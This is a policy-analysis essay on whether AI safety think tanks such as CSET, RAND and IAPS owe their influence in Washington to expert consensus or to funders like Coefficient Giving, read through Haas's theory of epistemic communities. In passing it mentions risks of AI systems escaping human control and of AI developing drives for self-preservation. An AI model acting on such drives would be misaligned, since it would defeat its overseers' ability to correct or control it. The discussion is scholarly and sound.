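# Expert Consensus or Funder Influence: What Explains the Policy Influence of AI Safety Think Tanks

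## Which institutes are at issue, who pays them, and what counts as policy influence?

AI safety think tanks are research institutes that produce policy advice on severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as the risk that a system could help someone build a biological weapon or escape human control. Some are independent, and others are part of universities or larger institutes. Between 2021 and 2026 they contributed to American export controls on chips, a presidential executive order, new government testing bodies and state laws. Observers disagree about why officials listened to them.

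Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported that several well-funded institutes had appeared in the capital within a few months. Most had links to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. One grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, funded several of them, and most of its money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Matsakis placed the groups in a single ideological tradition and urged lawmakers to hear people outside "this bubble". Berger and Oehlsen, who lead the grantmaker, instead describe in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* a concern about AI safety that attracted few philanthropists in 2015 and has since spread to prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and to the heads of the leading AI companies. Matsakis's description fits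 the funder-influence account, in which institutes gain influence because funders decide which people and ideas reach officials, or what those people say. Berger and Oehlsen's fits the expert-consensus account, in which uncertain officials defer to experts who agree with one another.

### The institutes

Five of the organisations in this dispute are think tanks in the ordinary sense. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University opened in 2019 to advise on technology and national security. RAND, a much older and larger policy research organisation, houses a Technology and Security Policy Center. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington defence institute that covers AI among many other subjects. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) began publishing in September 2023 and works on AI standards, international governance and "compute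 governance", meaning rules for the chips and data centres on which developers train AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a British institute that does research and trains people for the field.

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) tests whether the most advanced models can act as autonomous agents, and it helps companies and governments run such tests. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in San Francisco combines research with advocacy, and it registered its first federal lobbyist in 2023. The difference matters for any claim about influence, because a lobbyist asks for a particular decision, while an evaluator supplies evidence that officials may use in several ways. CSET, by its own account, neither lobbies nor advocates for policies.

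Matsakis also described two newer advocacy groups with other funders. Anonymous donors from technology and finance initially funded the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, and the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend said he was funding Americans for Responsible Innovation himself. Both founders had been active in effective altruism, so groups with different funders can still share an outlook.

### Who pays them

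Open Philanthropy took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* explains that it recommends grants and that much of the money comes from Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, which has no staff of its own. CSET is the clearest case of dependence on this source. Good Ventures' *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records the grant that launched CSET, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* (2021) records a large renewal.

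AI companies have also funded CSET, though with far less money. CSET's *Funding Policy* groups donors by how much they gave. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) is the only donor listed above $10 million. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, gave between $1 million and just under $10 million, and Microsoft and Scale AI each gave less than $200,000. Coefficient's three recorded grants total $101.9 million, at least ten times Google.org's contribution.

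RAND is funded mainly by government contracts. RAND's *How We're Funded* puts revenue for the 2025 financial year at $469.7 million, of which US federal agencies supplied about $334 million, or 71%. Contributions and foundation grants supplied another 19%, and private companies less than 1%. These figures cover all of RAND, including its work on health and schools, so they give little idea of who pays for its AI research. Coefficient made several gifts for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. He put one into the technology centre, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*, and divided an earlier, larger gift among a training programme, RAND's graduate school, a China research centre and a fund for work on emerging technology. Matheny was earlier the first director of CSET, so he has led both of the institutes with the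 largest documented grants in this group.

IAPS first received Coefficient's money indirectly, through Rethink Priorities, a think tank with ties to effective altruism under whose legal and financial umbrella it operates. Coefficient gave Rethink Priorities $2.7 million in 2022 to study AI governance. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy Strategy general support* and Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* (2025) record later direct support.

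METR fits the pattern less well. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced joint funding for METR and RAND from a group of donors brought together by TED, the conference organisation. METR's list of supporters now includes several foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the AI Security Institute, a British government body, but not Coefficient. However, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes, METR's head, acknowledged that AI developers give METR free access to their models, and she listed this among the organisation's conflicting incentives.

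CNAS draws on all three kinds of funder. An older donor list in InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*, a page from a partisan watchdog, shows Google, Facebook, the German economics ministry and the Japanese embassy each giving between $100,000 and $249,999. Coefficient has also funded CNAS. It is among the backers of CAIS too, but the only recent sum on record for CAIS comes from a different charity and appears in Kindora's *Founders Pledge Inc*, an aggregator's list of grants.

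| Recipient | Funder | Sum | Date | Share of recipient's budget | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Coefficient Giving | $55M over five years | January 2019 | Main funder, by CSET's account | Good Ventures |
| CSET | Coefficient Giving | $8M | Between the 2019 and August 2021 grants | As above | Good Ventures |
| CSET | Coefficient Giving | $38.9M over three years | August 2021 | As above | Good Ventures |
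| RAND | Coefficient Giving | $10.5M | October 2023 | About 2% of RAND's 2025 revenue | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | Coefficient Giving | $5M and $2.5M | 2024 | Under 2% of RAND's 2025 revenue together | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND's technology centre | Coefficient Giving | $6M | August 2024 | Unknown for the centre | Open Philanthropy |
| IAPS | Coefficient Giving | $2.9M | January 2024 | Unknown | Open Philanthropy |
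| IAPS | Coefficient Giving | $11.5M over two years | April 2025 | Unknown | Good Ventures |
| GovAI | Coefficient Giving | $2.5M | Undated | Unknown | Open Philanthropy |
| CAIS | Founders Pledge | $1.1M | 2025 | Unknown | Kindora |

The table is incomplete. It omits at least one earlier gift from Coefficient to RAND, in April 2023, and another to IAPS, in April 2024. Some entries also conflict or may overlap. CSET announced a funding increase of $42 million, about $3 million more than the matching database entry. Founders Pledge reported $1 million to RAND in 2025, and Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center* lists $1 million from the investor Jaan Tallinn to RAND's centre in the same year, which may be the same money. The most serious gap is the share of each institute's budget that these grants represent, since a $3 million grant could be a negligible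 part of one institute's budget and cover another's entire payroll. Fuller disclosure is feasible. *Support us*, the donor page of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, gives the month and exact sum of each large donation, including $22,732,096 from Coefficient in October 2026.

Coefficient's lead over other funders across the AI safety field is large but may be shrinking. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running list on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts its AI safety giving at $400 million in 2025, against $60 million from Longview Philanthropy. For 2026, the list gives $1 billion for Coefficient, $350 million for Longview and $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025. The $1 billion figure looks high because *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient will give away about $2 billion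 in 2026 for all causes, and roughly half of that goes to global health charities, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Spending the other half on AI safety would leave little or nothing for animal welfare, science and Coefficient's other causes.

### The largest funder's ties to the developers

Coefficient began work on AI risk in 2015, when the field was small. Berger and Oehlsen say that Coefficient was unsure which policies would help, so it paid for academic research, new institutions and training, and gave grantees wide latitude. They cite two studies, both from groups Coefficient had funded, of whether language models make biological attacks easier. One suggested that the models could help people with little laboratory training, while the other, from RAND, found no substantial increase in risk. These differing results are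 fair evidence against the idea that the funder dictates findings, but they have less bearing on which researchers get funded.

The connection with AI companies started in 2017 with a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. In *OpenAI general support* (2017), Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership in which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee safety and governance. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky, now Daniela Amodei's husband, works there too and led the 2026 revision of the company's safety policy, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*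 (the article discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder).

The OpenAI payment was a grant and left the couple with no shares. But Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, according to Forbes India, which reports that an estimate in mid-November 2025 valued the stake at $500 million. The couple had moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle early in 2025 to direct any large return to philanthropy and, in Tuna's words, "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

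The transfer removed the prospect of private gain. A weaker link remains, since a rise in Anthropic's value means more money to give away. But by Forbes India's figures, Moskovitz still had a personal fortune of about $11 billion and the foundation had another $10 billion, so the stake was roughly 2% of the total. Protecting that 2% would be a poor reason to distort a grant programme. The personal ties seem more serious, because they affect whom grantmakers know and trust, and the transfer could not remove them.

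Future donations could change the sums. All seven Anthropic co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which Transformer valued at $37.8 billion in early 2026, and Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of the company's executives. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". The OpenAI Foundation's endowment consists largely of a 26% stake in OpenAI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*. TNW concludes that the budget for scrutinising AI companies will come to rise and fall with those companies' share prices. That is a reasonable worry about 2026 and after, but it explains little about the institutes' earlier work, because the largest funder's money then came overwhelmingly from Facebook.

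Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, accuses Coefficient of refusing her organisation money "because they serve Anthropic's interests". An ordinary disagreement about tactics would explain the refusal just as well.

### Independence and disclosure rules

The institutes' written rules deal mostly with corporate money and the private interests of staff. IAPS takes no money from for-profit organisations and no funding that it believes might compromise its independence. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI developers, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation that an employee of a frontier AI company makes or directs. CAIS had no published policy on gifts from such employees when Transformer surveyed the field.

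CSET requires staff to report outside interests that overlap with their work. Managers keep the reports in a register, review it regularly, and may add a disclosure to a publication or take someone off a project. The register is internal, so readers have to trust that the process works. RAND publishes the names of donors who gave at least $100,000 in the year, but not how much each one gave.

RAND's procedure for individual papers is more demanding, as *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) shows. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and they acknowledge that several of their recommendations could enlarge its market. RAND gave independent reviewers the whole disclosure and asked them to check whether the methods or conclusions favoured the authors' interests. The disclosure does not mention philanthropic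 grants, though another co-author works at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory that Coefficient awarded $36.6 million in November 2025.

None of these rules limits how much one philanthropic donor may give, so an institute can refuse all corporate money and still depend on a single foundation to survive. The grantmaker acknowledged this problem in 2017, when it said it was often hesitant to provide too high a share of any organisation's funding and was less comfortable with its share at other grantees in the field than at OpenAI.

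### Four levels of influence

People who make claims about think tanks often conflate four achievements. The easiest is getting a topic discussed. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute met two dozen lawmakers within about two months of its launch, and news outlets reported its polls. But ChatGPT had already made AI one of the most discussed subjects in Congress, so many of those lawmakers would probably have taken it up anyway.

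Supplying an option means giving officials a design they did not have before, such as a test that developers must run or a threshold above which a rule applies. Supplying options and getting a topic discussed are both part of what political scientists call agenda-setting, which is influence over the problems and options that decision-makers consider. Credit is hard to assign even for this kind of influence. For example, some company safety policies use an "if-then" format, in which a developer promises certain safeguards if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. Berger and Oehlsen trace this format to several organizations, including METR, three AI companies, a British government department and the Carnegie Endowment.

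Drafting policy text is a more specific form of influence, and it can leave a paper trail. Embedded staff matter here. They work in a government or legislative office while an outside body pays them. Horizon fellowships place specialists in such offices, and RAND staff reportedly helped draft parts of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

Securing adoption is the hardest to show, because it requires some reason to think that the official would have decided otherwise, later, or in weaker terms without the institute. An institute can draft a bill that a governor vetoes, and its favourite proposal can be enacted for reasons unrelated to its work. Berger and Oehlsen list California's law SB 53 among the proposals they find valuable, which shows their preference but not whether their money helped to pass it.

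Meetings, citations and institutes' own claims are weaker evidence of policy influence than people on either side suppose. A meeting shows that an institute has access, but officials choose whom to meet and may prefer people who already agree with them. Officials can also look for a respectable report to cite after making up their minds. CSET's statement that policymakers across the political spectrum have relied on its research appeared in the announcement of a large grant, and an institute has every reason to describe its work that way.

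Matching text seems more solid and is useful evidence of contact, but it does not show who influenced whom. CSET takes part of its research agenda from questions that policymakers send in, and government agencies commission most of RAND's work, so a report that resembles a later rule may be an answer to the officials who wrote the rule. Both documents may also take their wording from a third. Dates help, because a proposal that an institute published before officials took any interest is harder to explain as a response to their requests. Even then, expertise and funder influence remain hard to separate, because a grant may have paid for the post of a researcher whose knowledge changed an official's mind.

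## How does epistemic community theory explain the influence of experts?

The expert-consensus account comes from a theory of international relations. The political scientist Peter Haas (1992) presented the theory in his introduction to a special issue of the journal *International Organization* on why governments cooperate over technical problems. Many rival theories explained a government's choices by its power, its wealth or pressure from groups at home, and assumed that the government knew its own interests. Haas argued that officials often do not know their interests on subjects such as ozone depletion or nuclear strategy, and that experts help them work these out.

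### What makes a group of experts an epistemic community

An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and knowledge that bears on policy. They may come from several disciplines and need not be natural scientists, but Haas requires them to share four things:

- **Normative beliefs**, which give members a reason to act.
- **Causal beliefs** about what produces the problem, and therefore about which policies would help.
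- **Tests of validity**, meaning common standards for deciding which claims to accept.
- **A policy enterprise**, meaning a common set of practices aimed at the problem, presumably because members think their work will improve human welfare.

Members of an interest group or social movement share values and an aim, but they may not agree about causes. Haas offers a test for distinguishing these groups from epistemic communities. If new evidence undermined the causal beliefs of an epistemic community, its members would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would carry on. The test is hard to apply because decisive evidence is rare in the fields where officials most need advice. It also assumes that members are free to withdraw, but an expert whose salary depends on the policy may find it hard to do so.

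Members of a profession, by contrast, share methods and much of their causal knowledge, but not a political purpose. Economists as a whole are therefore not an epistemic community, though Keynesian economists might be one. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Mai'a Cross (2013) gives the example of "Free Tibet" activists, who probably do not qualify because they are motivated by a moral imperative rather than professional expertise, though they may consult human-rights lawyers who do qualify.

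### From uncertainty to lasting policy

The causal chain begins with uncertainty, a term Haas uses fairly narrowly. Officials may have plenty of data and still not understand how a physical or social process works, or what each of their options would lead to. Often they notice this only when a crisis occurs. Uncertainty also makes ordinary political calculation harder, because leaders cannot easily tell which policy will keep them in power or who their allies will be.

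When officials look for advice, experts interpret the problem for them. They explain its causes, trace its links to other issues, design policies, and help officials work out what the state stands to gain or lose. They can also rule options out. If experts tell a minister that three of five proposals cannot work, the minister still makes the final choice, but from the remaining two.

Advice can be forgotten, so members of the community next take posts in government agencies, advisory bodies and negotiating teams. Haas names think tanks among the places from which they can gain leverage. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Policy Knowledge Epistemic Communities*, Haas (2001) tied success to the ability to persuade others, build up influence inside important institutions, and keep it over time. The last step, lasting adoption, depends partly on inertia. Ideas that enter during one crisis tend to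 stay until the next, because organisations seldom reconsider old choices before then.

Haas does not list the observations that would refute him, but they follow fairly directly from his argument.

| Step | What the theory predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Officials have no settled view of the problem or of their interests, often after a shock | Officials held a firm position before the experts arrived |
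| Demand for advice | Officials seek people with recognised expertise | Officials consult only people who they know will endorse their plan |
| Interpretation | Officials accept the experts' account of causes, and their preferences change | Preferences stay the same and only the stated reasons change |
| Entry into government | Members win posts through their expertise and act on the community's beliefs | Members owe their posts to patronage, or follow their agency's interests once inside |
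| Lasting adoption | The policy outlives the crisis and its first sponsors | The policy lapses when a sponsor leaves, although the experts still agree |

Haas expects power to limit what experts can achieve, so their failure to get a policy adopted would not refute the theory. He cites John Ikenberry's study of the economic settlement after the Second World War, which found that specialists could agree only in areas removed from the political fight. This concession is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a supporter can credit successes to the experts and blame failures on politics.

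### Arms-control experts and the 1972 treaty

Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, applied the theory to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet defences against each other's missiles. He used it to explain why two enemies agreed to leave themselves largely undefended. American strategists had argued that deterrence depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack. A defence good enough to stop retaliation might tempt its owner to strike first, and the other side would respond by building more missiles. The strategists concluded that both countries would be safer if their cities stayed exposed.

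No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so leaders could not check this reasoning against experience. According to Adler, their expectations came from causal theories and abstract models that carried authority because they seemed scientific and technical. Drawing on Adler's article, Cross describes the knowledge behind arms control as potentially "imaginary", since nobody could test it, and says that policymakers made it a self-fulfilling prophecy by treating it as proven. The case therefore fits the first and third steps of the theory well, but it also shows that experts can be influential without being demonstrably right.

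The strategists worked at universities and research institutes, including RAND, whose main funder was then the US Air Force. Thomas Schelling, one of the best known, spent time at both Harvard and RAND. The American government based its negotiations on the experts' ideas, which then spread to the Soviet Union, though not immediately. In 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued against missile defence to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected the argument. Five years later the Soviet government signed a treaty that restricted each country to two defended sites. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002, which fits the theory's fifth prediction well.

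Expert persuasion could explain the change in the Soviet position between 1967 and 1972, but so could a growing fear among Soviet leaders of an expensive race in missile defence that the Americans might win. These explanations are compatible, since the experts' theory was partly about such races, but the experts deserve less credit under the second.

Adler also found that the community was a collection of factions that shared common ground against their intellectual and policy rivals. This raises the question of how much agreement the theory requires and where to draw the community's boundary. A researcher who works backwards from the treaty could easily group together people who agreed on little else.

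The community was also not wholly independent in origin, since the US government, as Cross notes, initially selected it. The government also paid for much of the research, through RAND and other institutes, so it influenced who became an expert before the experts influenced policy. There is little reason to conclude that the strategists merely repeated what their sponsors wanted. The American missile-defence programme belonged to the Army, so an analyst funded by the Air Force could criticise it without attacking his sponsor's project. But tracing ideas from strategists to governments cannot show whether the same ideas would have won if someone else had paid for the research.

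Some people in AI policy have read the theory as practical advice as well as history. *The emergence of cooperation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that recommends Adler's article, likens his strategists to the effective altruism community. Its author had earlier drawn on Adler's work for lessons about governing military AI.

### Cross's revision

Twenty years after the special issue, Cross complained that scholars had hardly developed the theory and had applied it too narrowly, mostly to scientists. Her main change was to treat epistemic communities as stronger or weaker, whereas earlier scholars had asked only whether one existed. She expects more cohesive communities to have more influence, and she proposes four measures of cohesion: competitive selection and rigorous training, frequent and good-quality meetings, shared professional norms, and a common culture.

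Cross's evidence comes largely from the European Union. She reports that when senior military officials there receive firm instructions from their capitals that conflict with a consensus among their colleagues, they often skip the meeting and send a deputy to read the instructions out. She argues that the professional judgement of generals and diplomats can carry as much authority as that of scientists. Their authority depends on whether society recognises them as experts, which is more likely when they agree with one another and seem free from political interference.

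She also gives uncertainty a smaller role than Haas does. In her view, uncertainty is a normal condition of international politics, so epistemic communities are always at work rather than appearing only after a crisis. A crisis may lead officials to seek their advice, but more uncertainty does not reliably mean more influence. An expert group may need to establish itself years before a crisis to take part in policy discussions when it arrives.

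Cross collects several conditions that other scholars had identified as favourable to expert influence. Experts do better when they can reach all the necessary decision-makers, when they act early enough to shape the terms of debate, and when their rivals are divided. Respected quantitative data help, as does a proposal that fits the norms of existing institutions. Experts also have more influence on questions about natural systems, such as pollution, than on questions about society.

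These conditions are useful, but several of them, such as training programmes, regular meetings and an established presence in a capital city, cost money. A cohesive community might be the product of shared knowledge, a generous funder or both. Adler and Steven Bernstein, whom Cross quotes, call a group's shared worldview the "bubble" in which people live, and Matsakis used the same word to criticise AI safety groups in Washington. Evidence that experts train together, meet often and think alike is therefore consistent with both the expert-consensus and funder-influence accounts.

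### Objections and replies

Haas accepts that officials sometimes choose experts who suit them, and notes that they can then blame the experts if the policy fails. But he argues that these experts may still move the policy towards goals the officials did not intend. He adds that leaders may defer to specialists because they do not know which course serves their own interests. The second argument is stronger, but it applies only while leaders are unsure.

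Ronald Krebs accepts that experts may dominate technical questions, such as the consequences of pollution, but doubts that leaders turn to them on the basic issues of international politics. Cross responds that epistemic communities often work inside government, where they have direct access to decisions. This answers the doubt about access but raises the problem of selection again, because governments generally choose whom they employ.

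James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop argue that experts have to join political coalitions to achieve anything, and so end up bargaining like everyone else. Cross's study of European diplomats partly answers this objection. The diplomats had strong incentives to bargain for their own countries, yet she found that they tended to persuade their governments of the benefits of common action. It is less clear whether experts would behave the same way in a contested legislature.

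Karen Litfin criticized the theory by re-examining the ozone negotiations, one of Haas's own cases. She argued that the science did not dictate a policy, and that intermediaries between researchers and officials, whom she called knowledge brokers, gained power by deciding how to frame uncertain findings. If she is right, a study that credits the scientists may miss the people who did the persuading. Haas's theory can partly accommodate this criticism. He says that experts supply interpretations rather than raw facts, that they do not necessarily produce truth, and that members of a community act as gatekeepers for new ideas. A broker who shares the community's beliefs could therefore count as a member. But a broker may instead work for an agency or an advocacy group with its own aims, in which case the theory would attribute the influence to the wrong people.

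The most damaging objection here is that researchers tend to notice a community after its policy has succeeded, and then describe its members as having agreed all along. Cross observes that most studies examine single cases, and she suggests that her measures of cohesion could also help researchers find failed communities. Anthony Zito, a sceptic who studied European policy on acid rain, chose that setting because he expected it to favour experts, so a success there supports the theory only weakly.

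Haas had already proposed a remedy, in which researchers identify a community's members, establish their beliefs from early publications and testimony, and follow their activities. Researchers then ask which credible alternatives the community's influence ruled out, and consider other explanations for what officials did. They also compare countries where the community was active with countries where it was not, and policy before its involvement with policy after. Haas's method is close to process tracing, which tests rival explanations against the steps of a single case. It guards against projecting later agreement onto the past, provided that researchers establish the members' beliefs before they look at the outcome.

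### Why the theory says little about who pays

The gap exists partly because Haas and his colleagues were arguing against scholars who thought that power and wealth explained nearly everything. To show that knowledge could change what states wanted, they started with existing expert communities and traced their influence on governments. This left out the earlier question of who had paid for the communities' training, conferences and salaries.

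Haas mentions in passing the argument that funding agencies' leanings, along with career prospects, affect specialists' choice of research. He replies that experts do not all face the same pressures, and that informed study may detect or reduce distortions over time. He cites atmospheric scientists employed by a company who kept to their scientific beliefs even when these conflicted with the company's immediate economic needs. Their case is good evidence that employers do not always control what their experts say, but much weaker evidence about which experts get hired.

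Cross writes that it does not matter whether an epistemic community forms by itself, at the urging of a non-governmental organisation or at a government's invitation, because its origin has little effect on how its members behave once it exists. Even if that is true, a community's origin may still affect policy, because whoever convenes one group of experts may leave a rival group without staff or an audience.

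Haas asked why some ideas prevail over others. He conceded that, without a convincing answer, it is hard to treat ideas as independent causes of policy rather than as links between an earlier cause and the policy. Funding could be one such earlier cause, even when an expert sincerely persuades an official as the theory describes.

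## Do AI safety experts form an epistemic community, and how far do they agree?

The expert-consensus account requires a body of experts for officials to defer to, and in AI two groups could fill that role. One is the AI safety network, which consists of the think tanks, nonprofit laboratories, company safety teams and grantmakers that work on catastrophic risk. The other is AI researchers as a whole, a far larger group. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, found 165,226 authors on the AI papers they collected from a single preprint archive for 2020 to early 2024. An official who hears that "the experts" fear extinction probably thinks of the larger group. If only the network holds that view, an official who defers to it is taking one side of a dispute, perhaps unknowingly.

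### An early answer and what has changed

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied the theory to the whole "AI community", in which he included academics, engineers, graduate students, campaigners and some other technology workers. He thought it qualified as an epistemic community, with strong shared causal beliefs, common ideas of validity and joint policy projects. He belonged to that community himself, as he worked at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk.

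Belfield's evidence was mostly what these people did between 2013 and 2019. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter on safe and beneficial AI after a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. About 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed a letter on autonomous weapons, and 3,000 Google employees opposed a Pentagon contract that the company then decided not to renew. But a signature shows only that someone endorsed a letter, and Belfield asserted that these people shared causal beliefs without measuring those beliefs.

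Belfield found most of Cross's conditions for influence favourable, since the issue was new and uncertain and researchers had access to decision-makers. He left open whether the community would stay united, but he expected the subject to become more political, and it did. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, contrasts two American vice-presidents. At the British summit of 2023, Kamala Harris wanted to address the full range of AI risks, including threats to humanity as a whole, while at the Paris summit of 2025, J.D. Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety.

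The community also divided. Belfield lists OpenAI among the research groups the community had set up, along with the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which focus on harms from systems already in use. Few people would now describe these organisations as one community with one policy project.

### Safety researchers and their rivals

Researchers concerned with present harms, often called AI ethics or critical AI scholars, study problems such as surveillance, labour exploitation and racial bias. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a founding text from this camp, by the Distributed AI Research Institute, with one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest organisation devoted to extinction risk from AI. The Distributed AI Research Institute wants marginalised communities to help design technology and to be free to refuse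 harmful systems, even feasible ones. MIRI expects a misaligned superhuman system to disempower and kill humanity, and it wants international action to halt or strictly regulate development. In a third text, the investor Marc Andreessen treats regulation itself as the danger.

One text per camp is weak evidence, and because MIRI is at the pessimistic end of its camp, the comparison exaggerates the distance between a typical AI safety think tank and a specialist in biased hiring software. Still, the two sides disagree about causes as well as priorities. Ethics researchers trace harm mainly to inequality and to the people who own and deploy AI, whereas safety researchers worry about how a very capable system might behave. Ethics researchers also complain that speculative dangers distract officials from documented ones. Safety researchers can answer that a catastrophe might be irreversible,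 so governments cannot wait for documented harm before acting.

Part of the dispute concerns who belongs to the field. The simplest definition of AI safety covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that this definition conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. A narrower definition makes agreement easier to find because it excludes some likely dissenters.

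The ethics camp could also claim to be an epistemic community. Its members share a commitment to justice, a set of causal beliefs, a preference for evidence of actual harm, and support for regulation. Oldenburg and Papyshev credit them with informing the European Union's AI Act. So even if AI safety researchers meet Haas's definition, that alone cannot explain why officials in Washington would listen to them rather than to the ethics camp.

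### How the safety network produces knowledge

The main academic study of the network is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues. They describe four sites where the network's ideas develop and spread: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research papers, and prize competitions. They conclude that groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that the far future matters greatly) have merged into one community, and that its recruitment and research reinforce each other. They illustrate this with an imaginary student who joins a reading group, takes a job at an AI company because of what she learned in the group, and later reads safety research on the same forums that first drew her in.

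This study is based on the idea of an epistemic culture, which is a group's way of producing knowledge and deciding what counts as knowledge. Haas was instead interested in how recognised experts change policy. Ahmed and colleagues also use the term "epistemic community", but they define it by shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. Their definition omits recognised expertise, causal beliefs and a policy aim, so a group could satisfy it and still fail Haas's test. Their study is also purely descriptive, and they chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so they cannot show whether AI safety is more closed than other young fields.

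Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how closed the AI safety community is. Many researchers publish first on LessWrong, a community forum. The more selective AI Alignment Forum admits people who have earned the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify. In 2023 David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding academic venues, including that everybody they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

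Some of this has reasonable explanations. Academics long dismissed the subject as fringe, and even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Machine learning researchers of every kind now rely on preprints. However, safety researchers also often share offices, homes and funders, so they have fewer chances to meet well-informed people who disagree with them.

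### Haas's four features inside the network

The network of AI safety experts clearly shares normative beliefs. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers gave an average rating of 4.71 to the statement that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field's averages for this group are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that it contained only seven people. Most of them came through a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. Even so, the result fits everything else known about the network.

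The AI safety community only partly meets the requirement for shared causal beliefs. Members generally accept "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would have reasons to seek certain other things, such as its own survival. But they differ greatly over how likely this is to end in disaster. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives estimates of about 50% from Paul Christiano and almost 100% from Eliezer Yudkowsky, both of whom founded alignment research organisations. In Field's survey, safety researchers averaged only 3.71 on whether drives for self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in advanced AI, while academics averaged 3.35. Safety researchers seem to agree more about how a catastrophe could happen than about whether it will.

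The network does worst on shared tests of validity. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external adversarial test of its main claim. Nine did discuss their remaining risks or limitations. This was a pilot with a single coder, but by Navaie's calculation the true share of papers with independent verification is unlikely to exceed 28%. There is also no agreed method for estimating the overall danger. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), each estimate reflects its author's judgement of matters such as how soon advanced AI will arrive and how hard it will be to control. Safety researchers also have not agreed on what evidence would make them withdraw from policy debate, as Haas's test requires.

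Members share a policy enterprise in broad terms, since they want governments and developers to do more to prevent catastrophe, but they disagree about how. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, describes interviews in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he would leave if he did not believe his work there reduced the danger. Jeffrey Ladish had left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. MIRI goes further and is willing to stop development altogether.

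In Cross's terms, the network is an epistemic community of moderate strength. Its members disagree over remedies, but this does not disqualify it, because Adler's arms controllers were also divided into factions. The lack of agreed tests is a more serious problem, because without them officials cannot independently tell whether a consensus is well founded or only a shared habit of thought.

### How far AI researchers at large agree

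In May 2023 many well-known researchers signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing this risk should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no probability, date or policy proposal, which made it easier for company heads such as Sam Altman to sign along with academics. The statement is good evidence that the signatories thought the risk serious, but they were not a random sample of the profession.

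Surveys reach more ordinary researchers. AI Impacts, an organisation focused on existential risk, has polled AI researchers several times. It published the results of its December 2024 survey in September 2026.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024, as reported by SMARTmania | 1,489 answers | About 10% overall | Probability of human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18% |
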